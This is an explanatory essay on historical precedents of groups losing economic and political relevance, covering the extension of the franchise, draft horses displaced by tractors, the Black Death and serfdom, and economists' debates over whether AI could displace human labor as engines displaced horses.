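# Historical precedents of groups losing economic and political relevance

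## How does being needed turn into political influence?

Many groups have become less necessary to the economies and states they lived in. Machines took over the work of craftsmen, mechanized farms employed fewer workers, conscript armies displaced Japan's samurai, and settlers often wanted the land of colonized peoples more than their labor. Some of these groups lost political influence as they became less needed, while others kept it for generations. A few had very little influence even when everyone around them depended on their work.

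A group's economic relevance is how much others would lose if the group withdrew its labor, skill, taxes, land or military service. Its influence is its ability to change decisions that affect it, whether by law, votes, bargaining or threat. Foreign workers without legal residence have plenty of economic relevance but little influence. The sociologist Charles Tilly observed in *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* that employers have repeatedly sought them out for dirty jobs because they cost less than natives and because the threat of expulsion makes them more compliant and harder to organize.

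When relevance turns into influence, it is often through leverage, which comes from the disruption a group can cause by withdrawing or resisting. Workers can strike, taxpayers can refuse to pay, and soldiers can desert. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, reports that a demonstration strike helped bring about Sweden's suffrage reform of 1909. Property owners have often gained influence more easily, because the law attached political rights to property. In France after the revolution of 1830, a property restriction limited the electorate to about 0.75 percent of the population.

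Unlike the threat of a strike, the threat of revolt depends more on numbers and organization than on usefulness, because people whose labor nobody wants can still burn barns and storm ministries. Rights are different from both, since a vote counts the same after the voter has stopped working, paying taxes or fighting in wars.

### Bargains over money and men

Tilly's explanation of how European subjects acquired such rights begins with war. Before 1789, the French monarchy ruled mostly indirectly, through provincial estates, chartered guilds, judges who owned their offices, and financiers who lent the crown money in return for wide powers to enrich themselves. After about 1750, armies and navies grew so much that rulers found mercenaries less and less attractive. They drew troops from their own populations instead and imposed new taxes to pay them.

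People resisted, sometimes passively and sometimes in open rebellion, and officials responded with repression, persuasion and bargaining. In Tilly's account, these repeated dealings created direct rule, in which a hierarchy of state officials reaches from the capital into each locality. They also created citizenship, a tie that gives both the person and the state enforceable rights and obligations, without anyone having to plan this outcome. An earlier essay, Tilly (1985), had already argued that popular resistance to coercion forced would-be rulers to concede protection and limits on their conduct.

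In 1792, France came close to explicitly granting the vote in exchange for military service. The revolutionary government abolished the distinction between "active" citizens, who paid enough tax to vote, and "passive" ones, who did not. It did this largely because it held that men liable for military service should help elect the government they risked their lives for. Wage-earners without property gained the vote, though servants, vagabonds and criminals did not.

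The exchange did not secure obedience. When the Republic called for a mass levy of troops in March 1793, a large part of western France rose against it. In Seysses, a village near Toulouse, a witness reported an armed crowd calling for the regime's supporters to be killed because the government was exposing citizens to death. Some years later, almost every *département* south of a line from La Rochelle to Lyon listed at least 30 percent of its conscripts as missing. The state had granted the vote but still had to keep negotiating for soldiers, which fits Tilly's picture of citizenship as a continuing series of transactions better than it fits the idea of a one-time exchange.

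A ruler's concessions also depended on who controlled the resources. In regions of large noble estates such as Hungary, rulers won over nobles who commanded their own armed forces, while in commercial Holland the townsmen had much more influence. Tilly expected citizens to have less say where the state drew its revenue directly from exports, a claim historians can check by looking at oil states.

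His account explains why citizenship became so broad better than it explains which rights came with it. Mussolini, Hitler, Franco and Salazar all stressed the bonds of citizenship and needed taxpayers and soldiers, yet none of them let citizens choose the government. French women worked and paid taxes throughout the period but could not vote until the 1940s. Depending on a population gives rulers a reason to bargain with somebody, but it doesn't determine whom they bargain with or what they give.

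### Why an elite might give votes away

Poor voters can tax the rich, but a rich elite that fears revolution may still have a reason to give them the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that if the elite kept power and offered payments instead, it would face a commitment problem, meaning that the poor would doubt a promise the elite could later break without consequence. The poor can threaten revolution only at certain moments, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war, and they know that the elite will have no reason to keep paying once the moment passes. Giving them the vote makes later transfers believable because it changes who sets taxes in later years.

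The argument has an exact form. Let *N* be the yearly income of a poor person under elite rule without transfers, *D* the income of the same person in a democracy, where the poor majority sets taxes, and *R* the income after a revolution. Let *q* be the chance that the threat of revolution is live in any given year, and *β* the weight that people put on next year's income relative to this year's. Without giving up power, the most an elite can offer is *D* in the dangerous years and *N* in the quiet ones. The poor reject that offer during a crisis if

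*D* − *β*(1 − *q*)(*D* − *N*) < *R*.

The term after the minus sign is what the poor expect to lose in the quiet years. If *D* is also larger than *R*, the vote satisfies the poor but temporary transfers do not, so the elite extends the franchise to avoid a revolution in which it would lose everything.

In an invented society of 100 people, 80 poor people earn 50 a year each and 20 rich people earn 300 each, for a total income of 10,000. The highest workable tax is 40 percent, because at any higher rate people would move their capital into home production that the state cannot tax. The tax raises 4,000, which the state shares equally, giving each person 40. A poor person keeps 30 of the original 50 and receives 40, so *D* is 70, while *N* is the original 50. A revolution destroys 52 percent of the economy and leaves 4,800 for the 80 poor, so *R* is 60. The value of *β* is 0.9.

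If the threat arises in one year out of twenty, the elite's best offer is worth 70 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 20, or 52.9 a year. That is less than 60, so only the vote prevents a revolution. If the threat arises every second year, the same offer is worth 70 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 20, or 61, so the poor accept transfers and the elite keeps its monopoly of power. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) posted a correction to the article, so the exact threshold between the two outcomes may not be reliable, but both examples are well away from it. Both results hold even if the poor expect to receive the vote at the next crisis anyway, which would make them more willing to accept a transfer in this one.

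The model implies that a poor majority organized well enough to threaten revolt often is less likely to be offered the vote, because frequent threats make the promise of future transfers credible. Acemoglu and Robinson see this pattern in nineteenth-century Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe. Bismarck responded with a welfare program. Although all men over 25 could vote after 1870, parliament could not appoint ministers, and real power stayed with a Prussian oligarchy. Britain and France, where socialist parties and unions were weak, extended the franchise.

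Their best historical evidence is the timing of British electoral reform. In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to widen the franchise, but the House of Commons felt no pressure to act and was largely hostile. A sharp economic downturn followed, and riots broke out in Hyde Park in July 1866. The Reform Act of 1867 then raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

The voting figures are evidence against the rival explanation that Disraeli, who steered the act through the Commons, was trying to win votes for the Conservatives. The act increased the number of voters by 145 percent in the boroughs but only 45 percent in the counties, where Conservative support lay, and the party lost the election of 1868. A change in moral outlook does not explain the timing well either, since the ideas of Rousseau and Paine had circulated across Europe for decades before the Swedish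 and German elites extended the vote.

Acemoglu and Robinson, who built the model, also interpreted the histories of the four countries themselves, and they concede that the American evidence is more mixed. Some of the testimony also deserves less weight. Earl Grey told Parliament in 1831 that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow", but as a prime minister trying to persuade a reluctant Parliament, he had good reason to stress the danger of revolution whatever he believed. The threat of revolution also doesn't explain every extension of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute votes for British women mostly to changed attitudes, because the suffragettes used bombs and cut telegraph wires but never came close to overthrowing the state.

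The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote back. But France, which introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, removed 2.8 million men from the rolls in 1850 and had a coup the following year. A vote is still a more durable promise than a payment, because parties form around new voters and make it harder to exclude them again.

Tilly's account and this one lead to different predictions about a group whose work, taxes or military service loses its value. If the group's influence came from the state's need for its cooperation, that influence should weaken as the need declines. If it came from fear of revolt, it may last as long as the group can still organize and do damage.

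### Leaving, protesting and organizing

A discontented group can leave or press for change from within instead of rebelling. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice. He first used the terms for firms and organizations, then applied them to states in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978). The value of exit depends on the outside option, the best that a person or group can get by leaving. A worker with a better offer elsewhere can bargain even without a vote or a union. States have feared exit too, and Hirschman discussed how Ireland and East Germany reacted defensively when their people left.

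The threat of exit can strengthen voice, because those in charge listen more carefully to people who might leave. But exit can also weaken voice if the most energetic and best-connected members leave first, because those who stay lose their natural spokesmen. Hirschman at first assumed that voice required time, effort and even money, while exit generally required none of these. The wave of American protest after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970 persuaded him that this was too simple, and that in some situations people do not weigh the time and effort of protest as they ordinarily would.

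In ordinary times, though, the cost of voice creates a collective action problem, which the economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Everyone would gain from an effort, but each person would prefer that others make it. Suppose a successful strike would bring 1,000 weavers £10 each and cost each striker £3. Together they stand to gain a net £7,000. But if one more striker raises the chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point, that weaver gives up £3 for an expected return of one penny. Weavers who stay at work also get the higher wage if the strike succeeds.

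Olson concluded that large groups usually need an added incentive to hold together, such as compulsion or a benefit that only contributors receive. Small groups organize more easily because each member's share of the gain is larger and members notice who doesn't contribute. A few landowners may therefore have more political influence than a million laborers whose work is worth far more in total.

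Acemoglu and Robinson set aside the free-rider problem by assuming that revolutionaries can exclude anyone who stayed home from sharing the spoils. That may be plausible for seized land, but it is much less plausible for a wage rise or a new law, which also benefits people who took no risk. Their model therefore starts with a group that has already solved its hardest problem. Many declining groups never solved it, and losing a trade can destroy what organization they had by scattering the members and emptying the strike fund.

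### What counts as decline

A group is in relative decline when its share of income or influence falls, and in absolute decline when it has less than it had before. Relative decline can happen without absolute decline. Men who already had the vote in Britain before the reform of 1867 kept it afterwards, but their share of the electorate fell by more than two-fifths. Similarly, workers in a trade can earn more than their grandparents did while incomes elsewhere in the country grow faster. Income and influence need not move together either. A group may grow richer as it loses influence, or keep its seats in parliament while its members become poor.

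*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), among other work, argues that institutions serve people largely because they need people's labor, taxes and military service. If that is right, technology that removed the need could weaken people's influence over those institutions. This argument has drawn new attention to these histories.

Past cases can test the first half of that claim if we ask the same questions about each one. What did others stop needing from the group: its labor, skill, land, or readiness to fight? Who or what replaced the group, and could its members move to other work? Once the group was no longer needed, what votes, property, organization, or capacity to make trouble did it still have? Did it receive a buyout (a payment for giving up a privilege, office, property, or claim), a pension, a promise that was later broken, or nothing?

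## Why did engines displace horses, and could workers follow?

Farms, armies and cities depended on draft horses for centuries, then stopped needing them. The horses had no influence over people's decisions about them, so their history is the extreme case of what can happen to a group protected only by the value of its work. Economists have argued since at least the 1970s over whether workers could be displaced in the same way.

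### Canals and railways made more work for horses

A horse can pull about fifty times as much weight in a canal boat as in a cart. When canals began to spread in England around 1750, some people expected carriers to need far fewer horses. But cheaper transport led people to ship many more goods, and the demand for horses held up.

Railways competed with horses more directly. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 there was only one. But trains couldn't deliver to the door, and the extra passengers and freight still had to get to and from the station. The number of horses working in English transport roughly quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* reports that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Locomotives replaced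 horses on long routes but made their work on short ones more valuable.

The "lump of labor fallacy" is the mistaken belief that there is only a fixed amount of work to do. Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest that someone in the early 1900s might have dismissed worries about horses losing their work as a "lump of equine labor fallacy", since horses had come through every earlier change well.

### How the tractor became a general substitute

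Unlike the locomotive, the internal combustion engine eventually replaced horses in nearly all their uses. Horses disappeared first from the cities. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of American horses not on farms fell from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. On farms, the number of horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960. The cropland used to feed draft animals shrank from about 93 million acres in 1915 to 65 million in 1930 and 5 million in 1960.

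Farms changed more slowly because early tractors could do only a few of the horse's jobs. The gasoline tractors of the 1900s were huge and modeled on steam plows. They could plow and harrow, but they couldn't cultivate a field of growing crops or power the equipment they towed. The Bull of 1913 was the first small and agile model, and Henry Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first to be mass-produced.

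The Farmall, which appeared in 1924, could work between rows of growing crops. It was also among the first tractors with a power take-off, which lets the engine directly drive the implement behind the tractor. Rubber tires, which one manufacturer introduced in 1932, made tractors more useful for hauling and for working widely separated fields. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed horses.

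Until then, many farmers needed both. In 1940, 53 percent of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, 19 percent had both, and fewer than 5 percent had only a tractor. Olmstead and Rhode also estimated how much pulling power each source supplied on American farms:

| Year | Animals (million horsepower) | Tractors (million horsepower) | Tractors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 11% |
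| 1930 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 97% |

### The cost of keeping a horse

An owner who cares only about money will keep a horse as long as

*V* ≥ *F* + *U*,

where *V* is the value of the horse's work, *F* is the cost of its feed and *U* is all other upkeep, including stabling, veterinary care and the owner's time.

Tractors lowered *V* by competing for the same work and by making crops cheaper. But Olmstead and Rhode point out that, in the short run, tractors also made horses more competitive. Cheaper crops meant cheaper feed, so *F* fell too, and horses became cheaper to buy. By 1925 the real price of a mature horse was less than half its 1915 level.

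Horse prices fell even in places that had hardly any tractors. In the East South Central states, which include Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, yet horse prices there had halved since 1920 as northern farms and cities gave up their animals. Caterpillar dealers in California took horses in trade and shipped them to the South to reduce the supply in California. Cheap horses and the labor arrangements of cotton farming were among the reasons the South mechanized late.

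But cheaper feed didn't reduce the time farmers spent caring for horses. The Department of Agriculture estimated that by 1944 tractors were saving farmers 760 million hours a year in caring for draft animals, compared with 940 million in field work.

Comparative advantage did not keep horses in work either. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other work to do it than another producer would. Suppose that in a day a horse can plow 1 acre or haul 10 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plow 8 acres or haul 160 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but it gives up 20 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it plows, while the horse gives up only 10. The horse therefore has the comparative advantage in plowing.

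Suppose a farmer with one tractor and one horse has 4 acres to plow every day and sells any spare hauling capacity. If the tractor plows all 4 acres, it has half the day left to haul 80 ton-miles. If the horse plows one of those acres, the tractor has time to haul 100 ton-miles. The horse therefore adds 20 ton-miles by plowing, twice the 10 it would add by hauling.

At 4 cents per ton-mile, that contribution is worth 80 cents a day. If feed costs 30 cents and other upkeep costs another 30, the farmer keeps the horse and gains 20 cents a day. As tractors and trucks spread, the price of hauling falls to 2 cents per ton-mile, and the horse's contribution falls to 40 cents a day. Feed also halves in price, to 15 cents, but other upkeep stays at 30. The horse now costs 45 cents a day, so the farmer loses 5 cents a day by keeping it. Plowing is still the horse's best use and its comparative advantage,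 but neither fact guarantees that the work will cover its upkeep.

### Owners stopped breeding replacements

The number of horses fell largely because breeders stopped producing enough young ones to replace those that died. Slaughter accounted for less of the decline. Federally inspected meat plants slaughtered only 19,000, or 6 percent, of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940. That share later rose but never reached half. Many farmers felt attached to their old animals and kept them after buying a tractor.

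Olmstead and Rhode compared the price of a mature horse with the cost of rearing a colt. They called the ratio "Dobbin's q", a play on Tobin's q, the ratio of an asset's market price to the cost of reproducing it. When Dobbin's q falls below one, buying a grown horse is cheaper than raising a new one. A lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts relative to all horses by roughly 7 to 9 percent.

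By the mid-1920s, six important breeding states typically had less than a third as many registered breeding males as a decade earlier. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture reported that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the population. The average age of draft animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

Owners had therefore shifted most of their investment away from horses long before the animals disappeared. By the mid-1920s, horses still supplied most of the farm power in use, but they made up only 15 to 30 percent of investment in new power, except in the worst years of the Depression. The number of working horses understated how far the shift to engines had gone.

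### Leontief's warning

Wassily Leontief, the 1973 Nobel laureate in economics, believed that machines could displace workers from production as they had displaced horses. Leontief (1979) used the example of tractors replacing horses to criticize the usual measure of labor productivity, which divides output by the number of workers or hours worked. He developed the comparison in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted.

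In the chapter, Leontief imagined a telephone exchange with 1,500 operators that gradually installs automatic switchboards. Each remaining operator appears more productive as the others leave, and productivity becomes infinite when the last one goes. Output per worker can therefore rise while the need for workers falls.

Leontief accepted that earlier machines had raised wages because they replaced muscle but still needed people to guide them. He expected computers to replace much of that mental work too. He thought a worker who lost a job in one industry had no more guarantee of finding useful work in another than a horse did. A pay cut might delay replacement, just as a smaller ration of oats could delay the purchase of a tractor, but wages and rations could fall only so far while machines could keep improving. He considered creative imagination the only irreplaceable human faculty.

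In an article the year before, quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2016), he had written that past experience was no longer a reliable guide to technological change. Over the following decades, though, US unemployment mostly stayed well below its 1982 peak, and median real wages did not fall. That counts against any prediction of rapid displacement, but it doesn't settle the longer-term question, since a forecast in 1870 that engines would replace horses would also have looked wrong for more than forty years.

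Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, revived the comparison in a 2025 essay. He argued that engines improved steadily but reached "equivalence" with horses suddenly, and claimed that 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The farm figures show a much slower decline. Animal pulling power fell by 53 percent in those two decades, and the share of farms with horses or mules fell from 80 to 54 percent. It took until 1960 for the drop from the peak to reach almost 90 percent.

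Jones's description fits non-farm horses better than farm horses, since the number of non-farm horses fell by 89 percent between 1910 and 1925. On farms, tractors matched horses at one task after another, though farmers sometimes switched quickly once a better design was available. For example, general-purpose tractors rose from 38 percent of sales in 1935 to 85 percent in 1940.

### Would human work still pay?

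Many economists reject Leontief's comparison. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, call it "nonsensical" to suppose that machines could have a comparative advantage in every activity. They expect comparative advantage to leave most workers with useful tasks. They are right that the definition rules out an advantage in everything, but the plowing example shows that a useful task may still pay too little to live on. Mokyr and colleagues themselves think the government may have to supplement some workers' wages.

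Their historical argument is stronger. Early nineteenth-century machines replaced only a limited range of human activities, and they created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New products then led to whole industries that economists of the time had not foreseen. But horses also found new work until about 1900, so a long record of new jobs does not rule out a general substitute arriving later.

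In Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, a reply to Mokyr and colleagues, the hope is that machines will reduce the price of goods faster than they reduce the value of the median worker's labor. Under the rule for horses, this means the cost of living would have to fall faster than the value of the work. The farm horse's feed became much cheaper, but the value of its work fell even faster.

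In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) argues that people are in a better position than horses were because AI is not a perfect substitute for people. A perfect substitute would have the same advantage in every task, so a machine worth ten software engineers would also be worth ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. He believes engines came close to this with horses. That may be true of later models, though for years tractors plowed well but could not cultivate row crops at all. Horses remained useful until engineers closed those gaps, and Tabarrok concedes that advances in robotics could close similar gaps between AI and people. He also argues that a farm worker, unlike a horse, could learn to drive a tractor and produce more with it, and this distinction holds up better.

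The economist Brian Albrecht looks instead at where people spend the money that automation saves them. In Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026), he defines a collapse of human labor as a state in which nothing people buy involves human work at any point in its supply chain. When goods became cheaper in the past, people spent more of their income on services, which pay a larger share of their revenue to workers. In 1929, most American consumer spending went to physical goods, but about two-thirds now goes to services.

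Albrecht then supposes that AI takes over 85 percent of the economy and that people spend the other 15 percent on things such as elder care, live performance and skilled trades. If human labor accounts for at least 30 percent of the value of those things, labor's share of all income is at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045,

or 4.5 percent. He calls this the "absolute lowest possible bound", but it is only as secure as the two numbers he assumed. If people spent 2 percent of their income on such things and labor made up 10 percent of their value, the bound would be 0.2 percent. He rightly adds that workers can earn more in total while their share falls, but the economy would have to grow a great deal. If they started with 60 percent of income, it would have to grow more than thirteenfold for 4.5 percent to give them as much as before.

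The calculation therefore depends on whether people will keep paying for human work when machines can do the same job. The economist Philip Trammell considers this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and begins with a case in which they do. Let *K* be the quantity of machine-made goods a person consumes and *L* the quantity of human services, and let the person's satisfaction be

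10(1 − *e*⁻ᴷ) + (1 − *e*⁻ᴸ).

Even a mild taste for human work could in principle make labor's share of spending rise as machine-made goods become more plentiful. In a model where these goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1, each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before, so its price falls. If the quantity of human services (*L*) stays at 1, human work receives about 9 percent of spending when the quantity of machine-made goods (*K*) is 1, 52 percent when *K* is 5, and 99 percent when *K* is 10.

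Trammell doubts that this will happen, mainly because machines will make new kinds of goods as well as more of the existing ones. Americans drink far more soda than they did in 1940, but the share of soda sales that goes to original Coca-Cola has fallen from over 50 percent to under 20, because companies invented so many alternatives. Human services also take up time. Most people would not go back to riding a slow, bumpy horse even if it were free, and they may come to feel the same way about human drivers. Workers would also have to compete for spending with other things that remain scarce, such as natural beaches.

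Albrecht answers that new products would have to draw spending away from every kind of human service at once, and cites research that attributes most of the historical shift toward services to rising incomes rather than changing prices. But people bought those services when no machine could teach a class or nurse a patient, so their spending doesn't show how much more they would have paid for a human than for an equally good machine. Trammell admits that people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers play, and describes his own case as a collection of arguments of varying rigor.

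Albrecht and Trammell disagree less than they first appear to. Albrecht wants to show that labor's share need not reach zero, but his bound is 4.5 percent, and Trammell thinks a share below 5 percent would have many of the same consequences as zero for inequality and for who has influence. Trammell also thinks wages may well rise even as labor's share approaches zero.

A few horses found another role when their work disappeared, although Albrecht says they had nowhere else to go. In 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses and similar animals, about a fifth of the number that had worked on farms in 1918, and people kept almost all of them for recreation.

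### Property, votes and numbers

A horse whose work no longer covered its upkeep had no other source of income. People can own land, houses and shares, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people own all the private wealth in capitalist societies, including the machines. Someone with enough shares could live well without a wage, but most people own too little for this to protect them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of the population in every known society has generally held little more than 5 percent of the wealth.

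People can also vote, and voters already influence minimum wages and other rules that affect incomes. Leontief joked that if horses could have joined the Republican or Democratic Party, Congress could have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charged the cost to the military budget. For people, he proposed shorter working hours and payments to supplement wages. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people, unlike horses, can revolt.

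Owners also controlled how many horses were born. Only 1.5 percent of American farms kept a stallion in 1920, and owners gelded most male horses. When the price of a grown horse fell, breeders raised fewer colts, and within a few decades the population had shrunk to match demand. People decide for themselves whether to have children, and no owner reduces their numbers when wages fall. Most people who lost their work to machines would still be alive and need an income, and they could press others to provide one.

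## Does a shortage of workers give them power?

When engines reduced the demand for horses, breeders raised fewer of them. The Black Death instead reduced the supply of labor, killing a large share of Europe's workers while the land still needed farming. It can therefore help show whether people gain influence when they suddenly become scarce.

The plague reached Sicily in October 1347 and spread across Europe and the Middle East over the next five years. In *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020) estimate that the plague killed 30 to 50 percent of the population. About 55 percent died in England and about half in Italy, compared with 20 to 35 percent in the Low Countries and central Europe.

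The plague is a good test because it mainly changed the number of people. It left fields, tools and livestock intact and brought no new technology. Another reason is that deaths varied almost at random from town to town. Trento lost about 80 percent of its people and nearby Verona 45 percent, and neither a city's size nor its trade helps to predict how many died.

### Wages after the plague

The plague made many survivors poorer at first. Crops rotted in the fields, and English prices rose 27 percent between 1348 and 1350 while the government held wages down. Real wages, meaning what a wage can buy, fell by about 20 percent. In Florence, by contrast, the real wages of unskilled workers rose 87 percent in the same two years. But the city's rulers let wages rise only for urban workers. Farm laborers in the surrounding countryside became poorer, and those who left to look for better work had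 to pay fines.

English real wages then rose until the middle of the fifteenth century. Historians disagree about how much workers gained, because the figures come mostly from large farms and building projects and don't show how many days people worked. John Hatcher doubts that an ordinary farm laborer could find 250 days of work a year at the recorded rates. Some workers may have preferred more free time, since the number of holidays that didn't fall on a Sunday rose from 20–27 a year to around 40.

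Other evidence suggests that ordinary people were better off. English lawmakers noted in 1363 that the lower orders were wearing finer and more colorful clothes. The richest tenth of the population owned 65 to 70 percent of all wealth in the early fourteenth century and about 50 percent by 1450, although these estimates rely heavily on a few places in and around northern Italy.

A shortage of workers did not raise wages everywhere. Egyptian farms depended on irrigation works that took a large workforce to maintain. After the plague, the works fell into disrepair, floods damaged the fields, and some farmers turned to banditry. Real wages in Cairo fell even though workers were scarcer, because the survivors were less productive.

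### Why English lords could not hold on to their serfs

About half of England's people were serfs in 1300. A serf owed a lord labor or payments and could not legally leave without permission. After the plague, lords wanted to keep their serfs and hold wages at the old level. The government supported them by limiting pay through the Ordinance of Labourers in 1349 and the Statute of Labourers in 1351.

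The limits worked fairly well in the 1350s but became less effective over the following decades, partly because lords faced a collective action problem. Suppose 100 lords each employ 10 workers at 3 pence a day, and each worker produces grain worth 8 pence. Every lord makes 50 pence a day. If one lord offers 4 pence and attracts five extra workers, he makes 4 pence from each of 15 workers, or 60 pence. But if all the lords offer 4 pence, nobody attracts extra workers and each lord makes only 40 pence.

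The economist Evsey Domar suggested in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) that the uneven death toll also divided the lords. Those who had lost most of their peasants would have welcomed newcomers from other estates, while those who had lost few would have wanted to stop people from moving. He called the government's attempts to restrict labor under Richard II "somewhat halfhearted".

Workers could leave for other employers or for towns. Many risked a small fine for breaking a contract because a new employer would pay them much more. Towns needed people too, and the number of new freemen admitted to York rose by 365 percent in the year of the plague. Some towns elsewhere in Europe competed openly for migrants. Orvieto, in central Italy, offered them citizenship and ten years without taxes or military service.

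The Peasants' Revolt of 1381 was a response to high taxes and to lords' attempts to collect the dues that serfs owed. Peasants in northern France had rebelled in 1358 for similar reasons, and the nobility brutally suppressed them. Both revolts came when peasants had more bargaining power than before, but their rulers were demanding more from them.

English serfdom probably ended more because peasants left their farms than because they revolted. The historian Mark Bailey studied 28 manors in East Anglia, Oxfordshire and Buckinghamshire and found that serfdom was in sharp decline from the 1350s, a generation before the Peasants' Revolt of 1381. Peasants left farms where the terms were bad, and this weakened serfdom more than open resistance or formal grants of freedom did. Those manors may not be typical of the whole country, but serfdom also declined nationally, from about 2 million serfs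 in 1300 to 1 million in 1400 and a few thousand in 1500.

### The second serfdom

Lords east of the river Elbe imposed serfdom for the first time or made it harsher, mostly after 1500. This "second serfdom" lasted until the nineteenth century in much of the region. A theory that a shortage of workers always helps them cannot explain this change.

Domar argued that a shortage of workers gives landowners a reason to use force. In a country with plenty of good land, any family might be able to grow 100 bushels of grain a year on its own farm. A landowner who wants to hire that family must offer at least 100 bushels, which leaves no profit. If the government forbids peasants to move and a family can survive on 50 bushels, the landowner can take the other 50. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together, although any two can.

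He based the idea on Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. The government was fighting long wars and could not pay its soldiers from taxes, so it gave them estates. But peasants were leaving central Russia for newly conquered land along the Volga, and the soldiers could not compete with richer landowners for those who remained. The government gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

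Western Europe fits Domar's theory less well. He thought serfdom there had declined by 1300 because a large population made free workers cheap, yet half of England was still in serfdom then. He also admitted that his theory could not predict what would happen when a population fell, since that depended on what the government did.

The historian Robert Brenner made this the center of his objection in *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (1976). If western and eastern Europe lost similar shares of their people, but serfdom declined in the west and grew in the east, a shortage of workers alone cannot explain either result. Brenner believed the outcome depended on the relative power of lords and peasants.

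His conclusion is more secure than the comparison he bases it on. Jedwab and colleagues say that no one can estimate plague mortality for eastern Europe, so historians do not know whether the losses were similar. His objection also does not show that the shortage of workers had no effect. In a study of Bohemian villages, Klein and Ogilvie found that economic conditions, as well as politics, helped shape serfdom there.

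Other explanations concern what lords and rulers needed. The chapter *Exogenous Loss of Labor* in *Shocking Contrasts* (2023) argues that western lords could switch from grain to livestock, which needs fewer workers, while the soil and climate east of the Elbe made this difficult. In Prussia, estates worked by serfs were more common on land poorly suited to livestock. But Domar had found no sign that English sheep farming expanded in the century after the plague, so the switch may have come too late to explain serfdom's early decline.

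The political scientist Margaret Peters stresses military needs instead. Rulers who relied on nobles to fight for them had reason to give those nobles control over peasants in return. Rulers who could pay for armies with taxes and loans had less reason to do so. This fits Domar's account of Russia, and in both accounts peasants became less free because the ruler needed nobles more than he needed peasants.

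### When scarcity leads to more coercion

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) combines the opposing arguments in one model. A lord offers a worker a contract and at the same time decides how much to spend on coercion, such as hiring guards or influencing the courts. A worker who refuses the contract receives the outside option, *W*, minus a punishment, *g*. A worker who accepts decides how hard to work, which determines *a*, the chance of a good harvest.

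The lord pays a wage only if the harvest is good, and each extra unit of *g* lets the lord cut that wage by one unit. Coercion therefore saves the lord *a* × *g* on average, so it is more profitable when the worker works harder. Lords want more effort when *V*, the value of a good harvest, is high. They want less when *W* is high, because a worker with a better alternative costs more to motivate. A better outside option therefore reduces coercion, even though it gives workers more reason to leave.

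Scarcity raises both *V* and *W*. Fewer workers produce less grain, which increases its price, and employers outside the lord's control offer higher pay. If *L* is the number of workers, a small fall in *L* leads to more coercion when

−*V*′(*L*) > −*W*′(*L*),

with effort and coercion held constant. This means that the loss of workers raises the value of a harvest by more than it raises the outside option. If the outside option rises by more, coercion falls.

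In an invented example, let effort cost the worker −10[*a* + ln(1 − *a*)] shillings and let coercion cost the lord *g*²/20. The lord's best choice of *g* is then 10*a*, which gives a profit of

(*V* − *W*)*a* + 10*a* ln(1 − *a*) + 5*a*².

The table shows which *a* and *g* earn the lord the most in three situations. The last column shows what the arrangement is worth to the worker after subtracting effort and any punishment.

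| Situation | *V* | *W* | *a* | *g* | *W* − *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 14 | 2 | 50% | 5.0 | −3.0 |
| After the plague, few towns | 24 | 3 | 63% | 6.3 | −3.3 |
| After the plague, many towns | 16 | 6 | 46% | 4.6 | 1.4 |

Where there are few towns, the harvest gains 10 shillings in value and the worker's outside option gains only 1, so the lord uses more coercion and the worker ends up worse off than before the plague. Where there are many towns, the harvest gains 2 shillings and the outside option gains 4, so the lord uses less coercion and the worker ends up better off.

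Workers who run away may also fall into the hands of another coercive lord. If the chance of this is *r*, free work pays *w*, and the average level of coercion is *G*, then

*W* = *w* − *rG*/(1 − *r*).

If a runaway is as likely to be caught as not, the threat of recapture lowers the worker's outside option by the full *G*. Lords can therefore make their own coercion more profitable by returning one another's runaways.

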